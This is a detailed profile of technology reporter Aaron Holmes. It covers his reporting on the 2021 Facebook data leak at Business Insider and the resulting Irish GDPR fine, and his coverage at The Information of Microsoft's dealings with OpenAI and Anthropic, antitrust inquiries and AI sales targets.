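# Aaron Holmes: a technology reporter's career at Business Insider and The Information

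## Student journalism and Business Insider, to April 2022

Aaron Holmes is an American technology reporter at The Information, a subscription news site about the technology industry. Since joining in May 2022, he has mostly covered Microsoft, business software, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Before that, he covered security, privacy and workplace technology at Business Insider, a business news site with a broader readership. His most consequential story there was probably his 3 April 2021 report that someone had posted the phone numbers and other personal details of some 533 million Facebook users on a hacking forum, where anyone could take them.

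### The beat and the two outlets

A beat is the subject or set of companies that a reporter covers. Holmes's beat at The Information is enterprise software, the programs and online services sold to organisations rather than consumers, such as email systems, payroll, databases and office programs. An employer typically buys this software under a contract with a fee for each member of staff, and the person who signs the contract seldom uses the program every day. Neither buyer nor seller has much reason to publish the price or to disclose that staff have stopped using the program, so a reporter often has to find someone who has seen the contract.

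That person will often talk only if the reporter, who knows their identity, agrees not to publish their name. Employees of technology companies commonly sign confidentiality agreements, and one who describes an unreleased product or a lost customer may lose their job. Customers and suppliers have discounts and contracts to protect. Readers can't judge how close an unnamed source was to events or whether the source had a grudge. They have to rely on whether several people gave the same account, whether the reporter saw documents, how the company answered, and what it did in the following months.

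The two outlets also differ in their readers and sources of income. Business Insider writes for a general audience interested in business, money and careers, and earns money from both advertising and subscriptions. Its stories of wide interest can reach almost anyone, whereas The Information keeps most of its reporting behind a paywall. A promotional banner on its site advertised two years at $299 a year as a 25% saving, which implies an ordinary price of about $399. The company also sells group subscriptions and maintains organisation charts, a database of AI data centers and a list of business-software start-ups that might attract a buyer. These products are mostly for investors and executives. As a result, many people learn of The Information's scoops from other outlets' summaries.

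### Columbia and the internships

The fullest public account of Holmes's training is a hiring notice on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. *The Information hires Holmes to cover enterprise tech* (Roush, 2022) says he earned a bachelor's degree in English language and literature from Columbia University, was managing editor of the Columbia Daily Spectator, and held five internships. He was a metro intern at the Tampa Bay Times in Florida, a politics intern at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and a news intern at the New York Daily News. He also interned at Gotham Gazette, which covers New York City politics, and the Athens Banner-Herald, a local paper in Georgia. This was a fairly traditional route through local and political news, with no evident focus on technology.

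Holmes was managing editor on the 2018 board of the Columbia Daily Spectator, one of the paper's three top posts, alongside editor in chief and publisher. Students founded the Spectator in 1877, and it has been legally independent of the university since 1962. New boards take over around the turn of the year, so his term overlapped with the second half of the 2017–18 academic year. The Spectator's review of that year covered mass protests against speakers invited by the College Republicans, a weeklong strike by graduate students, and sexual misconduct allegations against faculty members. The paper had also used newly obtained records to report that Columbia faced five federal investigations over sexual assault, and it had looked into junior faculty who went into debt to pay for child care. The review has no bylines, so it doesn't show which of these stories, if any, Holmes reported himself.

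### Business Insider

Holmes's signed articles at Business Insider go back at least to November 2019. Roush wrote in April 2022 that Holmes had been a technology reporter there for the past two years, a figure about five months short. Roush may have rounded, or he may have counted from a change of job inside the company.

Holmes's recurring subjects included data exposures, in which outsiders can read records that a company holds about people, and, in 2020, contact-tracing apps. These apps typically used a phone's Bluetooth signal or location to log which other phones had been nearby, so that they could warn people who had spent time close to someone with COVID-19. The log was also a record of who had met whom, and much of the argument over the apps was about who should hold it and for how long.

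Holmes also covered the software that employers buy to monitor their staff at work, a subject that belongs to both privacy reporting and enterprise technology. He wrote about enterprise technology more generally too, so covering Microsoft's business products after he changed employers was a fairly small change of subject.

Holmes has discussed his reporting on Good Morning America, CBS Los Angeles, Cheddar and SiriusXM, according to his biography at The Information.

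### The Facebook data of 533 million people

On 3 April 2021, Holmes reported that a user of what Business Insider called a "low-level hacking forum" had posted Facebook users' personal data for free. Snopes' *Was the Personal Info of a Half-Billion Facebook Users Leaked Online?* reproduces his summary of the data: over 533 million users in 106 countries, including more than 32 million records from the United States, 11 million from the United Kingdom and 6 million from India. The records held phone numbers, Facebook IDs, full names, locations, birth dates, profile biographies and, in some cases, email addresses. Those three countries accounted for less than a tenth of the users affected.

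Alon Gal, a security researcher, had spotted the file on the forum. According to Engadget's *Personal data for 533 million Facebook users leaks on the web*, he first came across the data in January 2021, when users of the messaging app Telegram could pay to search it. In April, the whole file became free for anyone to download.

Business Insider tested the data before publishing. It took a sample and matched known users' Facebook IDs against the phone numbers in their records, according to Make Tech Easier. It also used Facebook's password-reset feature, which can reveal part of the phone number attached to an account. If the visible digits match the file, the record is very likely genuine. These are good tests of whether a file is real, and they need no inside source, but they can't confirm the figure of 533 million or show how many of the numbers were still in use.

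Other reporters looked at the file the same day. Catalin Cimpanu of The Record, a cybersecurity news site, separately reviewed samples and also found gender and job details. *Phone numbers for 533 million Facebook users leaked on hacking forum* (Dissent, 2021) reposted the opening of Cimpanu's report, which put the total at about a fifth of all Facebook users.

Facebook first responded through a spokesperson, who told Bloomberg, "This is old data that was previously reported on in 2019," and added that the company had found and fixed the problem. Bloomberg's reporters, Barr and Wagner (2021), in *Facebook data on 533 million users reemerges online for free*, credited Business Insider with the details of the leak. As far as anyone has shown, the data was as old as Facebook said, but that did little to address the concern, because most people keep a phone number for years and dates of birth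 don't change. Five days later, Dissent (2021), in *What Really Caused Facebook’s 500M-User Data Leak?*, excerpted a report by Lily Hay Newman, who granted that much of the information might already have leaked from somewhere else. Newman's point was that the file joined it all together and tied it to each person, which is the form a scammer wants it in.

The phrase "reported on in 2019" was also hard to interpret, because Facebook users' data had been exposed more than once. Fortune (2021) noted that in 2019 a researcher had found the data of 267 million Facebook users exposed online. That was a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm gained access to the data of nearly 87 million users.

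Facebook replied more fully within days in a company blog post, *The Facts on News Reports About Facebook Data* (Clark, 2021), which responded to the Business Insider story by name and conceded that there was "still confusion" about the data. Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, wrote that "malicious actors" had scraped the data from the site with automated software before September 2019, and that nobody had hacked the company's systems. He said they had used the contact importer, a feature that let people upload their phone contacts to find friends on Facebook. According to Clark, the file contained no passwords and no financial or health information.

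The following month, *Scraping by the Numbers* (Clark, 2021) explained the method, which it calls phone number enumeration. The scrapers start from a densely populated area where many mobile numbers are likely to belong to Facebook users. They have a computer generate every number that fits the local format. They then divide the list among many simulated phones, because Facebook limits how much any one device can look up and a single phone with millions of contacts would stand out. Each simulated phone uploads its share as if it were an address book. The importer returns information about the account behind each matching number, subject to that user's privacy settings, and the scrapers collect the results in their own database.

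This is practical even for a whole country. Suppose a country's mobile numbers have eight free digits, which makes 100 million possible numbers. If each simulated phone uploads 10,000 contacts, 10,000 simulated phones can cover them all. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from Clark.) Most guesses will match nobody, but they take the scrapers very little effort.

In remarks that Fortune (2021) published on 17 April, Gal argued that the case "shouldn't have even been considered a scraping incident", because phone numbers are private, appear on no profile, and came out through an exploit in the contact importer. Clark's first post had described the data as information from users' public profiles. Both descriptions are partly right. The names and biographies were on public profiles, but the phone numbers were not. The scrapers guessed the numbers, and the importer's matches showed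 whose they were. The harm came from linking numbers to named people, and on this point Gal seems to have the stronger argument.

"Exploit" is a slightly awkward word for it, though, because an exploit usually takes advantage of a fault, and Clark acknowledges in the second post that the importer returned information about matching contacts "by design". Nobody had to break into Facebook's systems, but that raises the question of why the company had built a lookup service that strangers could use at this scale.

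IAPP's *Documents highlight Facebook's plans to address future data-scraping incidents* (2021), a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, summarises a DataNews report on internal Facebook documents. Facebook intended to publish a blog post about its efforts against scraping and to inform users "that this happens regularly". Clark's second post closely fits that description. It presents scraping as a problem for the whole internet and names LinkedIn, Clubhouse, Strava and the exercise-equipment company Echelon as other targets. It also gives details of Facebook's efforts, including a team of more than 100 people working on data misuse, billions of suspected scraping actions blocked each day, and over 300 enforcement actions in the previous year. Clark acknowledged that there were "no surefire options" for getting scraped files taken down once they were in circulation,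 so the 2019 fix came too late for the people in the April file.

### The Irish investigation

Facebook's European business has its legal seat in Dublin, so the case went to the Irish privacy regulator. The Data Protection Commission (2022) opened an inquiry on 14 April 2021, eleven days after Holmes's story, citing "media reports into the discovery of a collated dataset" of Facebook personal data. It named no outlet, but Holmes's story was very likely among those reports, since Facebook and Bloomberg had both cited Business Insider. The story can't be called the sole cause of the inquiry, however, because Cimpanu had the same file on the same day.

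The Commission examined how Facebook Search, the Messenger contact importer and the Instagram contact importer had worked between 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, and September 2019, when Facebook changed the importer. The legal question was about design, under Article 25 of the GDPR. Article 25(1) requires a company to build data protection into a system through suitable technical and organisational measures, both when it plans the system and while it runs it. Under Article 25(2), a company may by default process only the data needed for a given purpose, and it must not open a person's data to an indefinite number of people unless that person takes some step to allow it.

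This framing made the dispute over the word "scraping" largely irrelevant, because a company can breach Article 25 without any intruder entering its systems. In his April post, Clark had advised users to review a setting called "How People Find and Contact You", but under the second paragraph of Article 25, a company can't leave all of that work to the user.

On 25 November 2022 the Commission found that Meta, the new name of Facebook's parent company, had infringed both paragraphs. It fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €265 million, issued a reprimand, and ordered the company to take remedial actions by a deadline. The Commission's public summary doesn't list those actions. Clark had written in April 2021 that he was confident the specific problem no longer existed, but the order suggests that the regulator still saw work to do. Because the case crossed borders, the Commission had to consult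 the EU's other data protection authorities. All of them agreed, so the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* (2022) describes the decision as the collective view of the EU's regulators.

Bertuzzi reports in *Meta Sanctioned With €265m Over Data Scraping Practices* that about 86 million of the people in the file were in the EU. That puts the fine at roughly €3 for each of them, or about 50 cents for each of the 533 million people in the file.

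The Commission announced the decision on 28 November 2022, more than nineteen months after opening the inquiry. By then Holmes had left Business Insider and had been covering enterprise technology at The Information for half a year.

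## Covering Microsoft and OpenAI at The Information, 2022 to 2024

On 12 April 2022, Roush reported that The Information had hired Holmes to cover enterprise technology starting in May. His beat was broad at first. That autumn, he wrote about hackers breaking into Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, and about Microsoft's plan to expand its staff in China to 10,000. He also identified seven cloud security start-ups that a larger company might want to buy.

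Later that year, Holmes covered a 20% fall in the shares of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, after it reported disappointing recurring revenue. He took this as a sign that a recession could hurt security software more than investors had predicted. He also reported with Becky Peterson that Twitter employees were worried about the state of the company's infrastructure.

Holmes wrote several short news items about Microsoft's attempt to buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $69 billion. Microsoft accused British regulators of relying too much on statements from Sony, which makes the rival PlayStation console. In December the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, sued to block the purchase. Microsoft answered that it needed Activision to compete with Sony, while its president, Brad Smith, raised the possibility of "creative solutions with regulators", as Holmes wrote in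 The Information. Holmes drew these items from court filings and public statements available to any reporter.

His exclusives from those weeks required more investigation. In two of them, he reported that customers of Microsoft and the networking equipment maker Cisco were resisting software bundles, which combine several products at one price, usually lower than the total for buying them separately. Bundles save money for customers who want most of the products, but make it harder for rivals that sell only one of them to compete. Holmes wrote about bundling several more times over the next two years.

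On 6 December 2022 (dated from Slashdot's *Microsoft Eyes 'Super App' To Break Apple and Google's Hold*), Holmes and Jon Victor reported in The Information that Microsoft had "recently considered" building a "super app" that would combine shopping, messaging, web search and news on smartphones. They cited "people with direct knowledge of the discussions", who said that top executives took inspiration from WeChat, the Chinese app owned by Tencent. Microsoft, which has no app store for phones, unlike Apple and Google, hoped that the app would bring more people to its search engine, Bing, and to its advertising. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account WDEZ carried. The report's claim is modest and hard to check afterwards, because companies consider many products that they never build.

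### What Microsoft and OpenAI gave each other

OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, six days earlier. Microsoft was already OpenAI's largest investor, and for the next two years most of Holmes's main stories were about how the two companies worked together and how each company's actions affected the other.

GeekWire, a technology news site, published the fullest account of how the partnership began after reviewing more than 200 documents. Many came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The exhibits are a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support his claims, but they're still much better evidence than either company's press releases.

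Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began with a computing deal in 2016, when OpenAI was running its research on Amazon's cloud. Sam Altman, then OpenAI's co-chair with Musk and later its chief executive, negotiated $50 million of donated computing from Microsoft over three years, and OpenAI moved to Azure. The next year, OpenAI asked for much more, about 10,000 servers, to train AI systems to beat professionals at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought this would cost far too much, and OpenAI went to Google for that project.

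In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another billion. In return, it got a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to provide its cloud computing. Microsoft had also contributed 85% of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions such as a merger or a change of structure. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that if OpenAI succeeded, most of the money would come from Azure. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing and had to buy it from Microsoft, so part of any investment was likely to return to Microsoft as sales.

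In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, but it did not disclose this until January 2023, when it invested another $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) publicly described the new investment only as "multibillion". It said it would use OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products and sell access to the models through the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets other companies build them into their own software. OpenAI (2023) confirmed on 23 January that Azure would remain its only cloud provider.

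Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* summarises documents obtained by the blogger Ed Zitron, which put the share at 20% and the payments for 2024 at about $493.8 million. Neither company had confirmed these figures. If both are right, the share applied to nearly $2.5 billion of revenue. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* shows that Microsoft also paid OpenAI until the companies revised their agreement.

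### Bing and Office, January to March 2023

The Information reported on 3 January 2023 that Microsoft was working on a version of Bing that used the AI behind ChatGPT. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the plans and said the launch could come before the end of March, according to *Microsoft aims for AI-powered version of Bing* (2023), a Reuters story in The Star. Rappler reported that Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment.

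Reuters and Axios' *Microsoft's Bing search has big ChatGPT plans* (2023) credited the Bing story to The Information rather than to a reporter. Holmes probably wrote it, since he covered Microsoft and wrote the follow-up within days. His authorship of the follow-up is more certain because "Ghost Writer: Microsoft Looks to Add OpenAI's Chatbot Technology to Word, Email" carries his byline and Kevin McLaughlin's.

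Holmes and McLaughlin reported that Microsoft had discussed putting OpenAI's technology into Word, PowerPoint, Outlook and other programs so customers could generate text from a simple prompt. The extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Looks To Add OpenAI's Chatbot Technology To Word, Email* attributes this to one person with direct knowledge. A second person told them that Microsoft's engineers had spent more than a year trying to build personalised writing tools by applying OpenAI's models to customers' private data. The reporters warned that the goals wouldn't be easy to achieve. Business Standard's *Microsoft may add OpenAI writing technology to Office, other apps* (2023) had summarised the story by 8 January.

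Microsoft launched a preview of the new Bing on 7 February, more than seven weeks before the end of March. Bass (2023) reported that it used OpenAI's technology to give conversational answers, much as described in the January story. Microsoft also added AI features to its Edge browser, which weren't in the January Reuters summary.

Office followed a little later, on 16 March, when Microsoft announced Copilot, which could summarise long emails, draft text in Word and animate slides in PowerPoint. Fortune (2023) reported that only 20 business customers had it at that point. This fits Holmes and McLaughlin's warning that the work was difficult, although companies often start with a small group for other reasons.

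Both January reports were right, and the Bing report was also right about timing. Axios pointed out that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI, had first claim to commercial uses of various OpenAI technologies, and was using OpenAI's image generator in Bing, so an informed reader might have guessed that a chatbot would follow. The unnamed sources supplied the specific products and the date, which were much harder to guess.

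The same month, Holmes and Amir Efrati reported that Microsoft was preparing to lay off thousands of employees, including some in units related to Azure. Microsoft soon confirmed that it would cut 10,000 jobs.

Holmes continued to cover Bing after the launch. By May 2023, he was reporting in The Information that the gains from its chatbot had begun to falter and that Microsoft was interested in a search deal with the Firefox browser. That month he also wrote up a report that Samsung had decided to keep Google as the default search engine on its phones.

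### Partners selling to the same customers

Holmes and McLaughlin wrote an article for The Information about why Microsoft depended on a start-up despite having its own large research division. They cited three employees who had worked on turning Microsoft's AI research into products and found the effort slow. Another person told them that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had repeatedly voiced the same concern to colleagues.

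In May 2023, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave Holmes a more vivid account on the record. It concerned a meeting the previous December about GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was not yet public. According to Lee's account in The Information, he was telling Nadella how impressed the researchers were when Nadella cut him off. Nadella said OpenAI had built the model with 250 people, while Microsoft's research team had 1,500, and asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?" A named executive recounting an embarrassing moment is unusually good sourcing for this beat, though the account still relies on one man's memory.

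Court records support the general picture that Holmes and McLaughlin reported, but not all of it. GeekWire quotes a June 2019 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, said he "got very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Scott was writing about technical ability, whereas the employees had mostly complained that research was slow to become products.

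Holmes meanwhile began to treat Microsoft and OpenAI as competitors. In March 2023 he and McLaughlin wrote an article for The Information whose headline described the companies as partners "Until They Vie for the Same Customers". He and Isabelle Sarraf covered OpenAI's effort to build a sales operation. In June he reported that OpenAI was planning to turn ChatGPT into a personal assistant for work, which would compete with Microsoft's products.

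The conflict comes from Microsoft's license to sell OpenAI's models. In 2023, a company could buy access to them from OpenAI or from Microsoft, through Azure. The models were largely the same, but Microsoft could add them to a customer's existing contract for other software.

In October 2023, Holmes reported in The Information that this was starting to affect the growth of OpenAI's corporate sales. Salesforce and Wix, both early customers, said they were using cheaper alternatives. Other customers had begun buying OpenAI's software through Microsoft because they could bundle it with other products, and Microsoft kept much of the revenue from those sales, he wrote. The Decoder's *Microsoft and Open Source give OpenAI a hard time* adds that GPT-4 could become costly for a company with thousands of staff using it, and that open-source models were among the cheaper options.

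This story is better sourced than most because it names two of the customers. It's harder to say whether later events confirmed it. GeekWire reports, citing figures from OpenAI's finance chief, that the company's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. That total doesn't settle whether Holmes was right, because he had written about pressure on one part of the business, and a company can lose some corporate sales to a partner while its total revenue grows quickly.

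A year later, in a November 2024 exclusive, Holmes reported that corporate spending on OpenAI threatened Salesforce and other sellers of business software. Salesforce could be threatened by the model's maker while also being a customer looking for a cheaper model.

### Regulators and the bundle

On 27 February 2024, Holmes reported that European Union regulators were examining whether Microsoft prevented customers from buying rival security software. He relied on a document that the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had sent to at least one Microsoft rival in January.

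The product was Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, which checks employees' identities and lets them sign in once to use all the cloud-based programs their employer has approved. Companies such as Okta and Cloudflare sell competing products. Holmes explained in The Information that most of Microsoft's business customers used Entra ID because it came with Office 365 and Teams, and that Microsoft didn't allow Office 365 customers to replace it with a competitor's product. A customer who preferred Okta might have to run both.

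Reuters confirmed the report within about a day, after seeing the document itself, and credited The Information with the earlier report. The Irish Times' *EU probes Microsoft’s security software practices* (2024) says regulators wanted to know whether customers could log in to Microsoft's services using only rival software or had to use Entra ID as well. The Commission told Reuters that it had received several complaints about Microsoft, including about Azure, and was assessing them under its standard procedures. Microsoft did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

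The Commission's statement was more cautious than Holmes's headline, which described "EU Antitrust Cops" investigating Microsoft. Officials were plainly questioning Microsoft's competitors, which is an investigation in the ordinary sense, but such inquiries can come well before a formal case, and many never lead to one.

Holmes also helped report on an unusual deal between Microsoft and the start-up Inflection. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, who had been running Inflection and had co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, to lead its consumer AI work. It also hired staff from Inflection. Natasha Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in The Information on how Inflection would pay its investors. By June, the FTC was investigating the deal. Holmes wrote in The Information that Microsoft had bought no shares in Inflection but had paid it $650 million, which Inflection's board passed on to shareholders.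 To investors, the deal therefore looked much like a sale.

British officials said that same month that they might act on Microsoft's cloud licensing, after Amazon and others complained that Microsoft made it cheaper to run Office on Azure than on their clouds. In November 2024, the FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft. Holmes had written a short item about the plan, but Bloomberg had the details of the investigation. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024), the agency had spent over a year informally interviewing competitors and business partners. Its questions about cloud computing, software licensing and cybersecurity overlapped with the European ones. Nothing public suggests that Holmes's February story prompted the American inquiry.

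### T-Mobile's $100 million

In September 2024, T-Mobile, the American phone company, announced that it would build a customer-service system called IntentCX with OpenAI. The system would draw on customer data and live network information, and could take some actions on a customer's behalf. T-Mobile didn't disclose the price.

Holmes reported in November that T-Mobile had agreed to pay OpenAI $100 million over three years, one of the largest contracts OpenAI had signed with a business customer. Raines (2024), in *T-Mobile is making a nine-figure bet on AI customer service*, confirmed that the price was new information. PhoneArena's *Unprecedented T-Mobile investment making employees wonder if jobs are on chopping board* gave the sum as "around" $100 million and added that the chatbot was supposed to handle most interactions without a human agent. Neither account explains how Holmes learned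 the figure.

Spread evenly, the contract comes to about $33 million a year, or less than 2% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue. That is large for a single customer, but OpenAI would need more than 50 such contracts to match that revenue. T-Mobile later said the system was live, according to the TelcoTitans headline *T-Mobile says joint OpenAI platform now live, ‘paying dividends’*, which confirms that the project went ahead. The companies don't appear to have confirmed the price, and a payment planned over three years can change, so the $100 million is best read as what T-Mobile had agreed to pay in late 2024.

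### The size and mix of the output

By April 2026, The Information's list of Holmes's articles ran to at least 108 pages with five on each, or 540 in total. The oldest date from about autumn 2022, so he averaged roughly three a week.

Most of Holmes's articles at The Information were short. Of 55 items on eleven pages of the list of Holmes's articles, dated from autumn 2022 to November 2024, 34 are news briefs with a one-sentence summary under the headline. Eleven are labeled "Exclusive", and Holmes shared the byline on five of those. Three are columns for AI Agenda, the site's AI newsletter, and seven are other longer pieces. These pages aren't a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

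The briefs cover earnings, layoffs, acquisitions and lawsuits, and some, such as "Microsoft's LinkedIn Nixes Plan to Move to Azure: Report" from December 2023, pass on other outlets' reporting. He had more room in his newsletter columns for technical subjects and smaller scoops. He used one to discuss small language models, which need less computing than the largest systems, and another in May 2024 to introduce MAI-1, a model Microsoft was developing itself. In October 2024, he reported in an AI Agenda column that Microsoft had struck deals with OpenAI's top rivals for its AI coding assistant.

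The labels don't always show which stories contained original reporting. The T-Mobile article is formatted as a brief and has no "Exclusive" label, but an older version of the list in The Information gives it Holmes's byline, and other outlets treated the $100 million as news.

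## Microsoft, Anthropic and AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's MAI-1 model, which Holmes first reported on in May 2024, was an early step towards relying less on OpenAI. By March 2025 the effort had grown, and Holmes reported that Microsoft was training a series of MAI models and testing models from OpenAI's rivals in Copilot. A customer that can switch suppliers usually gets better terms from its current one, and Microsoft and OpenAI had a lot to renegotiate, so the tests didn't mean that Microsoft was about to leave.

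In spring 2025, Holmes, Sri Muppidi, Stephanie Palazzolo and Erin Woo reported in The Information that OpenAI planned to "slash" the share of revenue it paid Microsoft once it had restructured itself as a more conventional company. Holmes also wrote a brief for The Information about a dispute over a contract clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The clause limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI had implied that it could soon declare it had done so, although there is no agreed test for AGI.

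Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms in October 2025. Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and a 27% stake worth $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Microsoft's strategy, adds that the relationship includes a $250 billion commitment to Azure.

The cut in revenue share took longer. In May 2026, Holmes had an exclusive on the renegotiated deal, which The Information's streaming show discussed in *OpenAI to Save $97B in Microsoft Deal* (2026). At the old 20% rate, Microsoft would collect $97 billion on about $485 billion of revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at a little over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so the saving must depend heavily on forecasts. Still, OpenAI got the kind of reduction that Holmes and his colleagues had said a year earlier it was planning.

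According to the episode's description, Microsoft has also doubled its $13 billion investment. This is hard to reconcile with a stake worth ten times that sum, unless the doubling refers to money Microsoft has received rather than the value of its shares.

Microsoft's own models made slower progress. In spring 2026, Holmes wrote a brief for The Information on new MAI models for transcription, speech and images, part of what he called a "small but growing catalog". In July, Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that MAI models had begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some tasks in Excel and Outlook and were handling tens of thousands of prompts a week. Copilot had over 30 million corporate users by October, so if each sent only one prompt a week, the MAI models' share would be well under 1%. More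 than two years after Holmes's column on MAI-1, Microsoft still got nearly all of its AI for Office from other companies.

### The turn to Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the main alternative to OpenAI. Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly plans to start using Anthropic models* summarises a September 2025 report in The Information that Claude would power some Copilot features in Office, with an announcement due "in the coming weeks". Engadget credits the outlet but names no reporter. In PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*, Microsoft responded without denying the report, saying that OpenAI would "continue to be our partner on frontier models". Microsoft brought Anthropic's models into Office the same month.

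Holmes's *Microsoft Hopes Anthropic Will Solve Its Copilot Problems* then described Office Agent, a new feature that produced complex presentations and spreadsheets from simple written prompts. Microsoft marketed the idea as "vibe working", after "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and let AI write it.

Using Claude in Office also meant letting Anthropic handle customers' data. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis for Microsoft's business customers, notes that in January 2026 Anthropic became a "subprocessor," a contractor that processes data on Microsoft's behalf. It argues that Microsoft was making Copilot a layer above competing models so that customers would depend on Copilot whichever model it used. It also warns that a second supplier would probably raise Microsoft's costs.

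Anthropic also became a more direct competitor that January, when it launched Cowork, an agent that takes over a computer to do office work across several programs, including Microsoft's. Holmes reported in *Microsoft Moves to Respond to New Threats From Anthropic* that product leaders at Microsoft had told colleagues that Cowork looked like a rival to the paid Copilot. He attributed this to one unnamed person who had attended the meetings, which is thin support, but Microsoft's later actions fit the account. According to Parekh, the company released Copilot Cowork, which resembles Anthropic's product, and included Claude Cowork in a $99 tier.

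Within about four months, Microsoft's relationship with Anthropic had come to resemble its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI, by contrast, had been a partner for years before Holmes began writing about it as a competitor.

### The dispute over sales targets

On 3 December 2025, Holmes reported in The Information that several Microsoft divisions had lowered salespeople's growth targets for certain AI products. Many of the salespeople had missed their goals in the fiscal year that ended in June. His sources were two salespeople in the Azure unit, who said Microsoft rarely lowered targets for specific products.

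Other outlets' summaries give more of the figures, most of which concern Foundry, an Azure service that companies use to build their own AI agents. In one American unit, fewer than 20% of salespeople reached a target of 50% growth in Foundry sales, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pushes back on report claiming it cut AI sales targets*. Microsoft cut another group's target from 100% to 50%. Asianet Newsable reports a new goal of roughly 25% for the fiscal year that began in July but doesn't say which units the goal covered.

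Holmes also named a customer, the private equity firm Carlyle. It had used Copilot Studio, another Microsoft tool for building agents, to automate meeting summaries and financial models. *Microsoft lowers AI software sales quota as customers resist new products* (2025), a Reuters story carried by DZRH News, says Carlyle told Microsoft that the software struggled to pull data reliably from other programs, and then cut its spending.

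Microsoft objected in a statement to Bloomberg that the story "inaccurately combines the concepts of growth and sales quotas", as quoted in Tangermann's *Microsoft's Attempts to Sell AI Agents Are Turning Into a Disaster*. A growth target is a percentage increase over earlier sales, while a quota is the amount a salesperson has to sell, usually in dollars, and often determines part of their pay.

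An invented example shows how a sales quota can rise when the growth target falls. Suppose a saleswoman sold $1 million of a product two years ago. Last year her growth target was 50%, which gave her a quota of $1.5 million, but she sold only $1.3 million. This year her manager halves the growth target to 25%. Because the new target is applied to last year's sales of $1.3 million, her quota is now $1.625 million, $125,000 more than last year's.

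In Axios' *Microsoft hiccup is the latest sign of AI anxiety* (2025), Microsoft said, "Aggregate sales quotas for AI products have not been lowered." This refers only to the total, so Microsoft could have lowered quotas for Foundry and raised them for other products. The statement is also compatible with lower growth targets across the board. Some summaries made the denial sound broader. Osipov's *Microsoft shares sagged on reports of weak sales forecasts for AI products*, for instance, reports that Microsoft told CNBC it hadn't lowered targets for its sales force.

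Microsoft had a point about the wording. The Reuters headline that day used "quota", and Holmes's second paragraph describes cuts in growth goals and then calls them "such quotas". The Information changed its headline to refer to "growth targets", according to Molla's *Microsoft drops after report that it lowered AI sales quotas*. But its description of Holmes's appearance on its show that day still referred to Microsoft lowering "AI agent sales quotas". Microsoft told Axios that it had objected before publication, so The Information could have used the more careful word from the start.

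Microsoft's shares fell by more than 3% at one point and recovered to about 1.5% down after the denial, according to Osipov, who put the company's market value at $3.6 trillion. The loss at the low was therefore roughly $110 billion. The fall shows how nervous investors were about AI spending, but it is very weak evidence of whether the story was right. Foundry was a small part of a company whose Azure revenue had just grown by 40% in a year. Much of Microsoft's AI revenue also came from AI companies renting its computers, as Molla notes from Holmes's story, and slow sales of agents to ordinary businesses wouldn't directly affect that revenue.

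In its quoted statements, Microsoft doesn't dispute the Foundry percentages or the account of Carlyle. Holmes was most likely right about lower growth targets in at least some units, and The Information's first headline probably went further than his evidence. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether individual salespeople's dollar quotas for Foundry fell, or how many units made the change. Holmes's two sources worked in one division and were less likely to know the targets set elsewhere.

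Later that month, *Microsoft's Nadella Pressures Deputies to Accelerate Copilot Improvements*, by Holmes, Woo and Efrati, described Microsoft's chief executive as its "most influential product manager", focused especially on making Copilot more essential to customers. This supports the wider claim that Microsoft's AI products weren't yet good enough for many buyers, though Copilot and Foundry are different products.

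### Agents and security

Agents also changed the rest of Holmes's beat. He wrote about agents that negotiate software contracts, which are useful in a market where buyers seldom know what anyone else pays. He also covered plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for shared standards that would let agents from different companies work with the same programs, so a customer could change agents without rebuilding every connection. But the companies also benefit when customers find it hard to switch. In autumn 2025, Holmes wrote a column in The Information on how OpenAI had made it easier to build agents and harder to switch models.

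Some of these stories were about whether companies would still need to buy business software. Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin covered Anthropic's claim that its AI could clone programs such as the messaging service Slack. The headline of their later column in The Information, "Businesses Still Dream of Using AI to Replace Enterprise Apps", suggests that few had managed it. A business that copies a program also needs someone to keep the copy secure and fix it when it breaks, which is probably harder than copying the screens and buttons.

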